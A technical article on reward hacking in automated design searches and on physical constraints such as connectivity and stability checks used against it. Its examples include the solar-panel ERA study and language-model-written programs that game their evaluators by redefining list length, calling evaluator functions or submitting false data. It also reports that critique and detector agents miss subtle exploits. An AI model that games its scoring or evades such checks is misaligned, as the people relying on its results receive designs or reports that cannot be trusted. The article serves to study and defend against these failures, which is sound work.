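# Physical constraints as a defence against reward hacking in automated design search

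## How a design search comes to cheat its simulator

A design search is an automated process that proposes designs for an object, scores them, and bases new proposals on the best ones. Building and testing every candidate would cost too much, so a program called the simulator computes how each would behave, and a scoring function turns the simulator's output into a single number. The optimiser is the part of the search that chooses what to propose next, with the aim of raising that number.

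A design can score well because it is good or because the simulator is wrong about it, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. One defence is to add physical constraints, which are explicit rules such as requiring a structure to connect to the ground or forbidding two solid parts from overlapping. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used such rules to fix a cheating search in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, a solar-panel study from Google.

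Design searches can do useful engineering work. Cyron (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, had a large language model adjust more than a thousand values in the computer model of a stent, the mesh tube that holds an artery open. The strain in the worst-loaded parts of the stent's bends fell by 32 per cent. A standard industrial optimiser with the same budget achieved about 10 per cent and then stopped improving. An earlier design from the search was 25 per cent better than the original on the search's own measure, and an independent, more detailed model still showed 14 per cent less strain. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the design improved in both models, which would be unusual if the gain depended on a mistake in one of them.

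### Propose, simulate, score, select

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the search loop in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. A generator alters some of the better-scoring programs, an evaluator runs and scores each new one, and the higher scorers become the parents of the next round.

In an invented example, a café wants shade at noon, with the sun straight overhead, on a patio ten metres by ten. A design consists of posts and pieces of cloth. The simulator puts one sample point at the centre of each square metre, 100 in all, and counts the points that have cloth above them. The score is that count minus 0.5 for each square metre of cloth and 2 for each post.

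The search starts from a sheet six metres square on four posts, which scores 36 − 18 − 8 = 10. The optimiser tries three variations. Adding two posts lowers the score to 6, a sheet of five metres by eight scores 12, and a sheet seven metres square scores 16.5. The optimiser keeps the seven-metre sheet and varies that. Some rounds later it reaches a sheet that covers the whole patio and scores 42. This design would suit the café, but nothing in the loop stops the search there.

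| Design | Cloth (m²) | Posts | Sample points shaded | Score | Patio shaded in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet 6 m square | 36 | 4 | 36 | 10 | 36% |
| Sheet 7 m square | 49 | 4 | 49 | 16.5 | 49% |
| Sheet 10 m square | 100 | 4 | 100 | 42 | 100% |
| Sheet 10 m square, no posts | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | none, the sheet falls |
| 100 loose scraps, each 10 cm square | 1 | 0 | 100 | 99.5 | none, the scraps fall |
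| The same scraps joined by 1 cm ribbons | about 2 | 4 | 100 | about 91 | about 2% |

Posts lower the score, and removing them raises it because the simulator doesn't model gravity. Removing the cloth between the sample points raises the score even more, since that cloth also lowers the score and provides no shade that the simulator measures.

### Reward hacking and its three sources

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, defines reward hacking as optimisation that finds unexpected ways to maximise the score without achieving the desired objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put the same idea in symbols in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey about language models. Here r\* is what the designer wants and r̃ is the proxy, which is what the scoring function measures. The proxy gap is Δ = r\* − r̃, and reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves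 towards candidates that raise r̃ while lowering r\*. The ribbon awning's true value to the café, on the same scale, is about 2 − 1 − 8 = −7, so its gap is about −98, compared with zero for the full sheet on posts.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy which overstates every candidate by the same amount still ranks them correctly. A search exploits the errors that change the ranking. "Cheating" here does not imply intent, because, as Wahi notes, keeping the high scorers is enough to concentrate a search on the scoring function's mistakes.

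Those mistakes come from three sources, and there are examples of each in evolutionary computation, a family of methods that produce designs by copying, varying and selecting them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from the field, many of which researchers had previously shared only as stories.

A search can cheat when its simulator omits some of the physics, as with the floating awning. Lehman and colleagues record another case, in which William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. The search returned very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point in space, which the model did not rule out.

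A design search can exploit numerical error in the physics that its simulator includes. A computer represents continuous shapes and motions with a finite number of sample points, which is called discretisation, so its results are only approximate. The scraps of cloth exploit this because the simulator models shade at only 100 places. In the 1990s Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim, with bodies of jointed blocks and simple neural controllers. The simulator computed their motion with Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant over each short time step. This works for ordinary movement but accumulates error in fast movement. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and gained enough spurious energy to shoot through the water. Nick Cheney's soft robots, also in the collection, exploited a time-saving rule that gave simpler bodies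 longer time steps. Bodies of only a few cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that the simulator applied to push them out also moved them along.

Topology optimisation, a mainstream engineering method, can also exploit errors in its simulator. It decides which cells of a grid should hold material, and it can produce checkerboards of alternating solid and empty cells. The solver divides the part into small blocks called finite elements, and *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) traces the checkerboards to the artificial stiffness that simple elements give them. *Lagrangian-Eulerian Multi-Density Topology Optimization with the Material Point Method* (2020) calls the results "optimal mathematically but meaningless in reality". The usual cure is a filter that smooths the material over neighbouring cells.

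**The objective can measure the wrong thing**, even if the simulator is perfect. Sims scored his walking creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead of legs, the search produced tall rigid towers that fell over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. Falling is physically realistic, and a falling tower does move fast. The awning's score has the same kind of flaw because it counts shade only at noon. If the sheet hangs three metres up, its shadow will have moved three metres sideways by the time the sun sinks to 45 degrees, leaving 30 square metres of the patio in full sun.

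Engineers already distinguish omitted physics from numerical error. NAFEMS's *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet for users of engineering simulation, describes verification as checking that the computation solves its equations accurately, which includes estimating discretisation error. Validation checks whether the model includes enough physics for the question, which only experiments can establish. A search makes both checks harder to rely on, because engineers validate a simulator on designs that people would draw, and an optimiser soon produces designs unlike those.

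### What a physical constraint can reach

A design that breaks a hard constraint is invalid, whatever else it achieves. A soft constraint, or penalty, only lowers the score, so gains elsewhere can outweigh the violation. For example, if four posts cost 8 and the penalty for a floating sheet is 5, the design still scores better without the posts.

*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) distinguishes relaxable constraints from unrelaxable ones, which must hold for the simulator's output to mean anything. A budget limit is relaxable, because the shade computed for an over-budget awning is still correct. If the simulator has no gravity, a rule that the awning must be supported is unrelaxable, because the simulator would otherwise compute shade for a sheet that would really be lying on the floor. Le Digabel and Wild also describe hidden constraints,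 which nobody has stated to the optimiser. These usually show up when the simulator crashes, but a violation can also go unnoticed. The earliest use of the term that they know of, from 1967, concerns the design of a condenser. After each calculation, someone had to check that the Reynolds number, which indicates how turbulent a flow is, was high enough for the equations to apply. An exploit is often an unnoticed violation of a hidden constraint, and adding a physical constraint makes that hidden constraint explicit.

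A physical constraint works best when the simulator omits some physics. If the simulator has no gravity, a rule that every piece of cloth must connect to the ground through other pieces or posts supplies the part of gravity that matters here. A constraint works indirectly against numerical error, by keeping designs in the region where the approximation is good. The support rule alone would allow the ribbon awning, which scores 91, but a minimum width of one metre for every piece of cloth would exclude both ribbons and scraps. The alternative is to repair the simulator, for example by adding sample points. A physical constraint does little against a wrong objective, because a falling tower and an awning that shades the patio only at noon are both physically possible. The solution there is to change what the score measures, as Sims did when he let each creature settle before scoring its movement.

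The simulator still has to rank the designs that satisfy the constraints. *Fidelity Regret* (2026), on the design of genetic circuits, describes the risk of misplaced confidence in this ranking. A checker can verify a design's syntax and topology, but unmeasured simulator error can still put physically valid designs in the wrong order.

A design is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints as written, even if nobody could build it. Lehman and colleagues report an evolved optical system that outperformed two published families of designs by a factor of two and met the full formal specification, but had a lens more than 20 metres thick. No expert had thought to forbid such a lens, and Lehman and colleagues note more generally that scoring functions often leave out what experts know implicitly.

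### Repair by iteration

Practitioners usually deal with exploits one at a time. According to Lehman, an intuitive scoring function first produces a surprising, unwanted result that makes sense only in hindsight. The experimenter then patches the function, which may allow a different exploit that needs its own patch. This happened when Peter Krcah tried to breed jumping creatures. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. The search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which toppled and swung its foot into the air. This improved the "jumping" score nearly tenfold, although the creature did not jump.

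Patching the simulator does not always work. After the physicists changed their carbon model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same position, the next search produced excellent energies by breaking another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman observes that experimenters tend to see such failures as their own mistakes, made before the real experiment began, and so leave them out of their papers. The published record therefore probably understates both the number of exploits and the number of failed patches.

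### Searching over programs instead of parameters

Most of the early searches described each design in a fixed format, as either a list of numbers or a set of blocks and joints from a fixed menu. If the awning search had varied only the dimensions of a single sheet and its number of posts, it could still have removed the posts but not cut the sheet into scraps. Many newer searches have a language model write and rewrite a program that generates the design. Brenner and colleagues say this is why their method suits problems with no natural list of parameters. Georgiev and colleagues add that many good mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, so a search over programs can succeed with thousands of times fewer candidates.

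The same freedom widens the range of exploits. Wahi proves a simple version of this. If a larger search can reach every candidate that a smaller one can, its worst possible proxy error is at least as bad, because the larger search can also reach the smaller one's worst case. The result does not show which exploits a search will find, and a narrow search can find a nearby flaw that a broad one misses.

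A program, unlike a list of numbers, can also cheat by acting on the code that scores it. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. Reward hacking was a frequent failure, even though AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. One participant described a program that defined its own type of list and redefined its "length". *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that a program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash to route data between cloud servers searched the running code for the evaluator's own functions and used them to try out answers. On the same task, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that the simulator calculated a plan's cost from network data submitted by the program itself. Some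 programs submitted false data, which reduced the calculated cost to a fraction of the true cost.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hack with an inflated score can dominate the selection of parents and spread through the whole population. Oved and colleagues measured this on a task of scheduling 300 database transactions, where the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring distinct programs all used that exploit. Requiring every transaction to appear in the schedule reduced the advantage from 5.06 times the result of independent sampling to 1.02 times. Like physical constraints, this rule checks the output. Such checks can reject an incomplete schedule or a floating panel, but they offer no protection if the program can alter the data or code they rely on.

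## The solar-panel study and its repair loop

A fixed solar panel collects morning and evening light poorly. When the sun is low, its rays strike a horizontal panel at a glancing angle and spread over a larger area, so each square metre receives less light. The fraction received is the cosine of the angle between the rays and a line perpendicular to the panel. In Boston at seven in the morning on the summer solstice, the sun is about 20 degrees above the horizon, so the angle is 70 degrees and its cosine is 0.34. A horizontal panel therefore gets about a third of the direct light it would get by facing the sun. Mounts that follow the sun recover much of the loss, but they are too bulky and expensive for most roofs.

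Bernardi, Ferralis and colleagues (2012), in *Solar energy generation in three dimensions*, asked whether panels arranged in three dimensions could collect this light without moving. They built small structures from silicon cells about three centimetres across and measured them outdoors. On a June day, a cube with an open top and cells on both sides of its walls produced 2.25 watt-hours, compared with 1.22 for a flat cell covering the same base. On a November day, a tower with ridged faces produced 21.5 times as much as a flat panel. But such structures need 1.5 to 4 times as much cell area as flat panels for each unit of energy.

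Bernardi and colleagues also wrote a simulator, which predicted 2.27 watt-hours for the cube and 1.01 for the flat cell. They call its agreement with the measurements excellent, which is true for the cube. But the simulator underestimated the flat cell's output by 17 per cent, so it predicted that the cube would produce 2.25 times as much energy as the flat cell, when the measured ratio was 1.84. They suggest that the real cells collected scattered and reflected light that the simulator does not model. Errors that differ between shapes can mislead a search that compares them.

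The same group had already searched for better shapes in *Three-dimensional photovoltaics* (Myers, Bernardi and Grossman, 2010). They used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the better designs, to arrange 64 triangular panels inside a box. The triangles moved independently, and no stated rule required them to touch each other or the ground. The search converged on a box with its faces caved in towards the middle. To save time, they traced only 100 rays per triangle during the search, then recalculated the final designs with 10,000. A design that scored well only because of where the rays happened to fall would have scored lower in the second calculation. They report no exploits.

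### The simulator

Brenner and colleagues gave the 2012 paper to Antigravity, Google's coding agent, and asked it to reproduce the main results. Antigravity found the original code online, got it running and obtained the same energies for the flat panel and the open cube. It also found several small errors, including one in how the code calculated the angle of light after a reflection. The study therefore started from a simulator that its creators had compared with real panels, after Brenner's team had corrected the known bugs.

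A design consists of flat triangular panels. Every six minutes from sunrise to sunset on 21 June, about 150 times in all, the simulator goes through five steps:

1. It computes the direction of the sun from the date, time and location.
2. It divides each panel into small sub-cells and traces a ray from the centre of each one towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, that sub-cell is in shadow.
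3. It finds the incidence angle θ between the sun's direction and the perpendicular to the panel.
4. It calculates how much of the light enters the panel and how much reflects off the cover.
5. It follows the reflected light to the next panel, adds what that panel absorbs, and stops there.

For direct light, the power from one panel is

P = I · cos θ · T(θ) · A · η

where I is the strength of the sunlight, T is the fraction that passes through the cover, A is the unshaded area and η is the cell's efficiency, set at 12 per cent. Sunlight weakens as it crosses more air, so I = 1488 × 0.7^AM watts per square metre, with AM = (1/cos z)^0.678 and z the sun's angle from the vertical. T comes from the Fresnel equations, which describe reflection at a boundary between two materials. The cover has a refractive index of 2.2, so it reflects 14 per cent of light that arrives head-on and more at glancing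 angles.

These equations give the following outputs in Boston at midsummer:

| Panel | Sunlight (W/m²) | Incidence angle | Share entering the panel | Output (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, noon | 1,027 | 19° | 86% | 100 |
| Flat, 7 a.m. | 711 | 70° | 75% | 22 |
| Upright and turned towards the sun, 7 a.m. | 711 | 20° | 86% | 69 |

At seven in the morning the upright panel produces three times as much as the flat one, which is why walls help. They also cast shadows on other panels, so a good design has to balance the two effects.

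Stopping after one reflection saves computing time and loses little accuracy. Bernardi, Ferralis and colleagues explain in the preprint of *Solar Energy Generation in Three-Dimensions* that each further reflection carries only the reflected fraction of the one before. When 14 per cent is reflected each time, light that has reflected twice amounts to about 2 per cent of the original. To get the day's energy, the simulator averages the power at each pair of neighbouring time steps, multiplies by the time between them and adds up the results.

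The scale of the designs is unclear. Brenner and colleagues describe a box 20 metres by 20 metres and 10 metres high. A flat panel covering that base would produce about 40 kilowatts at noon, but they report a peak of 122.7 milliwatts for their flat panel. The equations give exactly that figure for a panel 35 millimetres square, the size of the cube that Bernardi's group simulated. The reported energies therefore fit a tabletop model, and the paper does not explain the conversion between the two scales. The scale affects how to interpret the exploits because a half-millimetre gap is more than 1 per cent of the model's width but only one part in 40,000 of the width of a 20-metre structure.

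None of the five steps accounts for weight, support or wind. The triangles also have no thickness, and a panel casts a shadow only if a ray from the centre of some sub-cell hits it. These simplifications matter little for a cube that someone has already built, but they matter more in a search, which can put triangles anywhere.

### ERA and the function it had to write

The team searched for better designs with Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. ERA keeps every program it has tried in a tree, where each program is the child of the one it came from. In each round it picks one program and shows the language model the code and its score. The model writes a new version, which ERA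 runs, scores and adds to the tree.

ERA picks the program u with the highest value of

rank(u) + c · (1/n) · √N / (1 + V(u))

Here n is the number of programs in the tree, V(u) is one plus the number of u's descendants, N is the sum of V over the whole tree, and c is a constant that Aygün and colleagues set to 1. The first term favours programs that rank highly, and the second favours those that ERA has explored little. Every program stays eligible, so when one line of work stalls, ERA can branch off from a much earlier program.

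Because ERA uses ranks instead of raw scores, a program that inflates its score a millionfold gets no more preference than one that narrowly leads. As a side effect, this limits how much a single exploit can dominate the search, but the program with the inflated score still ranks first and ERA still returns it as the best result.

Aygün and colleagues compared the tree search with taking the best of 1,000 independent attempts, using five language models on two tasks, and the tree search did better in nine of the ten comparisons. As a safeguard in their gene-sequencing task, they chose programs on one dataset and reported results on others. The solar study lacked this safeguard because it used the same simulator to select designs and to calculate their reported yields.

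ERA itself contains no physics. Google Research's published reference code, *ERA*, requires the user to supply one function that generates a solution and another that runs and scores it. Any rule about what counts as a valid design has to go into the scoring function or the language model's instructions, which the model might not follow.

For the solar search, the language model had to write a function called generate_geometry that returns a string of numbers, nine for each triangle, giving the x, y and z coordinates of its three corners. For example, "0 0 0 20 0 0 20 20 0" is half of a flat panel lying on a roof 20 metres square, and "0 0 0 20 20 0 0 20 0" is the other half. Changing every z coordinate to 10 lifts the panel to a height of ten metres. The format cannot describe a post or a frame, so a panel can only rest on other panels or on the roof.

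An advantage of plain numbers is that a string of coordinates cannot redefine the length of a list, as one AlphaEvolve program did. All the exploits that Brenner and colleagues report are in the shapes themselves, where physical constraints can act.

### Propose, simulate, detect, patch, relaunch

The early searches used reward hacking to produce designs that scored about four times as high as a flat panel. One search left panels unsupported in mid-air. After a patch, another used slivers less than a millimetre wide and closely stacked panels, which let light through solid material without casting a shadow. The search also placed panels outside the permitted box to escape shading.

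Brenner and colleagues used a loop to deal with these exploits. ERA proposes designs, and the simulator scores them. Antigravity and the human expert running the search check the results for violations of physics. Antigravity then writes a Python patch that either corrects the simulator or adds a constraint, and ERA starts a new search with the patch in place.

The repair loop depends on detection, the only step that brings in knowledge the scoring function lacks. It is hard to tell how much of the detecting the human did. The text credits Antigravity with identifying the floating panels and proposing the fix, but the workflow diagram has Antigravity working "together with human expert driving the search". For the slivers and stacked panels, the paper mentions only a "closer examination", without specifying whose. The study therefore shows that an agent and an expert together found these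 exploits, but not that the agent alone would have known to look for them or found them.

The early exploits were probably easier to notice because their scores were so high. A design that collects four times as much as a flat panel is suspicious when the open cube collects little more than twice as much. An exploit that added 3 per cent would look like ordinary progress, and a reviewer who looks hardest at surprising scores would probably miss it.

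Having the same agent detect exploits and write the patches is convenient because the agent puts whatever it understood about the problem straight into the code. But one blind spot can then affect both steps, and the human expert is the only independent check in the loop. For instance, an agent that doesn't think of wind loads will neither flag a flimsy design nor write a rule against it.

The paper omits much of what a reader needs to judge how well the loop works. Brenner and colleagues do not say how many rounds they ran, although their account implies at least two patches, so readers cannot tell whether exploits were becoming rarer or the team stopped looking. They also do not report false alarms, so good designs may have been rejected too. They describe the connectivity check in a paragraph but do not publish its code, and they mention overlap penalties only in the conclusion, without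 giving their sizes.

The team didn't state a rule for ending the loop either. It went on to its final searches once it had "fixed attempts to reward hack the physics simulator", which can only mean that the reviewers found no further exploits. How much confidence this deserves depends on how many exploits the reviewers would normally catch, which nobody measured.

Google's announcement makes it less clear how many searches there were. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, describe the project's result as a fan of 500 triangles that traps scattered sunlight. The paper contains no such design, and the simulator it describes does not model light scattered by the sky. The fan may come from a search or a version of the simulator that the paper doesn't describe.

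### Checking before, during and after a search

In the solar study, detection comes after a search has finished. Two other 2026 accounts describe checks at different times, but neither check eliminated reward hacking.

AlphaEvolve's interface has a critique agent that reviews an experiment before it starts. A full run can take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so finding a flaw in the evaluation function afterwards can mean that much of that time and computation was wasted. AlphaEvolve's developers listed the reward-hacking patterns they knew, and the critique agent compares each new set-up with that list. Users can also test their code on a small scale and look at pictures of the output before they start a full run.

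Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed the mathematicians in their study after three or four weeks of use. They report that the critique agent was good at finding common problems in advance, but that exploits still often appeared once the search was running. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The users responded much as the solar team had, by launching an exploratory run, watching what it did, changing the set-up and starting again.

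This is to be expected, because a check limited to the set-up can catch a flaw that has caused trouble before, but many exploits become apparent only when a particular design uses them. A critique agent reading the solar simulator might have flagged the lack of gravity, but it would have had more trouble predicting that a certain spacing between panels would defeat the shadow test.

The evidence for the critique agent is also limited. Bäuerle and colleagues describe several of their tools as simple first versions and acknowledge having little evidence that they work. They don't count how many exploits the agent caught or missed. Their participants also had no strict computing limits, so they could discard a bad run and try again. The solar team was in a similar position, since its main final searches tried only 200 designs each.

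Vesper, the system presented in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, checks for exploits during the search. After each program receives its score, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper doesn't let a flagged program become a parent, so the exploit can't spread to later generations.

The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. When a strong model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wrote the programs, the second agent flagged 7.8 per cent of them in one version of the system and 16.6 per cent in another. It flagged none of the programs from a weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. With the detector off, some of the strong model's programs scored more than ten billion. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so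 their radii can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers applied a simple physical constraint by discarding every score above 3 from these runs.

After that exclusion, the detector made no visible difference to the strong model's best valid score, which was 2.63599 without it and the same or slightly lower with it, depending on the version. The weaker model did worse with the detector on, because the checks used part of a fixed budget and left less for new programs. These figures don't support the claim by Vesper's developers that detection improved the strong model's search. However, they come from only two runs per version on one problem, so they don't rule out a benefit elsewhere.

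Cheating was also easy to catch in the circle problem. A score of ten billion is obviously wrong, and one line of code can reject it. But an exploit that let the circles overlap very slightly could score 2.64 and pass that test, so catching it would depend on the second agent's judgement. Nobody reports how often that judgement was right, so some of the flagged programs could have been legitimate, and subtle hacks could have gone unflagged.

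Vesper removes the offending program but leaves the flaw in the evaluator, so a later program can exploit it again and the second agent has to catch that program too. The solar team's patch closes the flaw for every later design. It adds little work per design, and a given design always gets the same result. But the patch applies only the rule that someone wrote down, and a later search may find a way around it.

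## Graph checks that a structure is connected and supported

The best design from the first solar search, Candidate 104, collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel. Several of its panels hung unsupported near the top of the ten-metre box. Brenner and colleagues attribute the gain to light that passed beneath the raised panels.

A panel hovering above another can collect extra light because its shadow falls further to the side when the sun is low. Suppose one panel 20 metres square lies on the roof and another hovers ten metres above it, with the sun shining parallel to one side. If the sun is e degrees above the horizon, the upper panel's shadow is offset by 10/tan(e) metres. At noon on the summer solstice in Boston, e is 71 degrees, so the offset is only 3.4 metres and the shadow covers most of the lower panel. At seven in the morning, e is 20 degrees, so the offset is 27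 metres and the shadow misses the lower panel. The pair then collects twice as much light as a single panel.

Real panels would also collect this light if they could hover. But without posts, only other panels could support the upper one, and those would cast their own shadows. The simulator has no gravity, so the search could leave out the supporting panels.

### Counting the panels that connect to the ground

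Antigravity's patch treats the structure as a graph in which each triangle is a node and a link joins any two triangles that share a corner. A breadth-first search starts from the triangles that touch the ground, then visits those one link away, then two, and so on until it finds no new ones. Any triangle it has not reached is floating.

Computers store most coordinates with tiny errors, so two corners that should coincide may differ in the last digit. The patch therefore scales each coordinate and rounds it to a whole number. Each corner gets a key made of three whole numbers, and two corners count as shared if their keys match. Brenner and colleagues describe the patch only in words, but it could look like this, with a cell size h and a penalty P that the programmer has to choose:

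```
for each triangle t:
    keys[t] = the three corners of t, each written as
              (round(x/h), round(y/h), round(z/h))

queue   = all triangles with a corner at rounded height 0
reached = the same triangles

while queue is not empty:
    t = take the first triangle out of queue
    for each triangle u that is not in reached:
        if t and u have a key in common:
            add u to reached and to the end of queue

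if reached has fewer triangles than the design:
    score = score - P
```

Here is a small example with four triangles:

| Triangle | Corners (x, y, z, in metres) | When the search reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0), (10, 0, 0), (5, 0, 10) | At the start, because it touches the ground |
| B | (5, 0, 10), (15, 0, 10), (5, 10, 10) | After one link, through the corner (5, 0, 10) |
| C | (15, 0, 10), (15, 10, 10), (5, 10, 10) | After two links, through two corners of B |
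| D | (5, 12, 10), (15, 12, 10), (10, 20, 10) | Never |

The search reaches three of the four triangles, so the design loses P. Moving one corner of D from (5, 12, 10) to (5, 10, 10) would connect D to B and C, and the design would pass.

A fixed penalty doesn't help the optimiser find that repair. D incurs the same penalty whether it is two metres or two millimetres from its neighbour, so moving it closer gains nothing until it touches. *Investigating the Interplay of Parameterization and Optimizer in Gradient-Free Topology Optimization* (2026), a study of searches for stiff beams, bases its penalty on the shortest distance needed to join all the separate pieces, so bringing them closer improves the score straight away. The study also uses the rule to avoid simulating disconnected beams, which can make the solver unstable and produce meaningless stiffness values. Connectivity is therefore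 an unrelaxable constraint in Le Digabel and Wild's terms.

### Gaps, edges and single points

Rounding to keys produces errors in both directions. With cells of 1 millimetre, corners at 0.4 and 0.6 millimetres round to 0 and 1, so the check treats them as separate although they are only 0.2 millimetres apart. Corners at 0.6 and 1.4 millimetres both round to 1, so the check treats them as joined across a gap four times as wide. Smaller cells would reduce the largest gap that can pass, but would make tiny arithmetic errors more likely to put matching corners in different cells. A more consistent method is to measure the distance between corners and treat them as joined if it is below a stated tolerance. Gaps smaller than the tolerance still pass, but the result no longer depends on where the cell boundaries fall.

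The check also misses some real contacts. Suppose the top edge of a wall runs from (0, 0, 10) to (20, 0, 10) and a roof panel rests one corner on the middle of it, at (10, 0, 10). The panels touch, but the wall has no corner there, so the check counts the roof as floating. It therefore penalises a design that may be good, unless the search splits the wall into smaller triangles with a corner at the point of contact.

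*Procedura* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a language model writes programs for machines and vehicles part by part, uses a stricter rule. It merges matching corners as the solar patch does, but links two triangles only if they share a whole edge. Under this rule, A and B in the example would be separate objects because they meet only at a point.

Their check ignores any loose piece whose longest dimension is less than 1 per cent of the whole object's. They measure length because a thin sheet encloses almost no volume. In an earlier version of their system, one loose piece spanned 70 per cent of an object but made up only 1.9 per cent of its volume, so a volume limit could easily have let it through. However, the check compares loose pieces with the largest solid and doesn't test whether the object touches the ground, so it would pass a solar collector that hovered in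 one piece.

Lin and colleagues test the quality of joints separately. The contact area must be at least a fixed multiple of the square of the joint's nominal size, and the parts may not overlap by more than a set depth. The system rejects a part that fails, but after three attempts it adds the part anyway with a warning, for a later stage to repair. Lin and colleagues removed several stages of their system to measure what they contribute, but they didn't do this for the connectivity or contact checks, so how much these help is unknown.

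The solar patch doesn't test contact area. If triangle D is removed from the example, the remaining three pass, although B and C form a roof ten metres square that rests by one corner on the tip of A. If the roof weighs 10 kilograms per square metre, its total weight of about 9,800 newtons acts 7.1 metres from the point of support and produces a turning force of about 69,000 newton-metres. Contact at a single point can push upwards but can't resist turning, so the roof would fall. *eCNNTO* (2026), a study of neural networks that speed up structural design, lists both isolated pieces and parts that touch only at a corner as defects.

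An optimiser could also satisfy the patch with a useless support. A triangle ten metres tall and one millimetre wide at the base would connect a hovering panel to the roof. It would use 0.005 of the 800 square metres that the solar study allowed and cast almost no shadow. Brenner and colleagues don't report any such supports. Their next search did produce slivers less than a millimetre wide, but they think the optimiser made those to exploit the ray tracing.

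Weak attachments can be hard to define in code. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Censored Sampling for Topology Design*, point out that automatic checks can miss thin links and partly detached supports even when they are obvious to an expert. They asked people to label generated structures as sound or faulty, trained small classifiers on those labels, and used the classifiers to steer the generator. Fewer than 100 labels were often enough for training. But they tested the method on a few failures chosen in advance, so their results don't show how many weak attachments it would catch in general.

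### Testing whether the structure can stand

A more demanding test is to calculate the forces. A structure at rest can stand only if the forces on every part cancel out and the turning forces do too:

ΣF = 0 and Σ(L × F) = 0

Here F is a force on the part and L is the lever arm from the part's centre to the point where the force acts. *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (Pun, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses this test in BrickGPT, a language model that designs toy-brick objects one brick at a time from a written description.

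Each brick has weight, and its neighbours can push it up, down or sideways. The studs that hold bricks together create friction, which can stop a brick from lifting off the one below. A solver looks for forces that balance every brick while obeying Newton's third law, so if one brick pushes up on another, the second pushes down on it equally hard. When several solutions exist, the solver chooses the one that relies least on friction.

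Each brick then gets a stability score. If D is the largest friction force needed to hold it down, and F_T is the most that the studs can provide, the score is

s = (F_T − D) / F_T

The score is zero if D exceeds F_T or if no set of forces balances the brick. Pun and colleagues set F_T at 0.98 newtons. The whole structure counts as stable only if every brick scores above zero.

For example, suppose an arm weighing 0.1 newtons (about 10 grams) sticks out from a tower. Its centre of gravity is 80 millimetres beyond the tower's edge, and the studs that hold it down are 8 millimetres inside the edge. Balancing the arm takes 0.1 × 80 / 8 = 1 newton of friction, which is more than the studs can provide, so the arm falls. If its centre of gravity were only 40 millimetres out, the arm would need 0.5 newtons and the score would be 0.49. A connectivity check would pass the arm in either position.

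A brick with no connection to the baseplate always scores zero on the force test because nothing opposes its weight. A separate connectivity check is therefore needed only to save time.

BrickGPT doesn't run the force test after every brick. That would be slow, and many sound structures are unstable while half built. It uses two cheaper procedures:

- **Rejection sampling** checks each new brick for a permitted size, a position inside the grid and no overlap with existing bricks. If the brick fails, the model tries again.
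- **Rollback** starts once the structure is complete. If any bricks score zero, the program finds the earliest of them, deletes it and every brick added after it, and repeats this until what remains is stable. The model then continues from there.

Pun and colleagues tested the effect of each procedure on 250 descriptions:

| Version | Valid structures | Stable structures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither procedure | 37.2% | 12.8% |
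| Rejection sampling only | 100% | 24.0% |
| Rejection sampling and rollback | 100% | 98.8% |

"Valid" means that the bricks have permitted sizes, stay inside the grid and do not overlap. Pun and colleagues give no separate figure for connectivity, but a floating brick makes a structure unstable, so at least 98.8 per cent of the full version's designs must have been connected to the baseplate. With rejection sampling alone, 76 per cent of designs were unstable, but the results don't show how many of these had floating bricks and how many had connected bricks under too much strain.

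The 98.8 per cent figure comes from the same force test that controlled the rollback. The program kept trying until a design passed or it had used 100 rollbacks, and only 1.2 per cent of designs reached that limit without passing. The figure therefore shows that the procedure usually finds a design that satisfies the force model, but not that the force model is correct. Robots and people built some of the designs, which is better evidence for the model, but Pun and colleagues don't report a success rate for these builds.

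A force test for the solar collectors would need the weight of the panels, the strength of the joints and the expected wind, none of which the design format includes. A connectivity check took much less work to add because it needed only the coordinates the search already produced.

### Putting the rules into training

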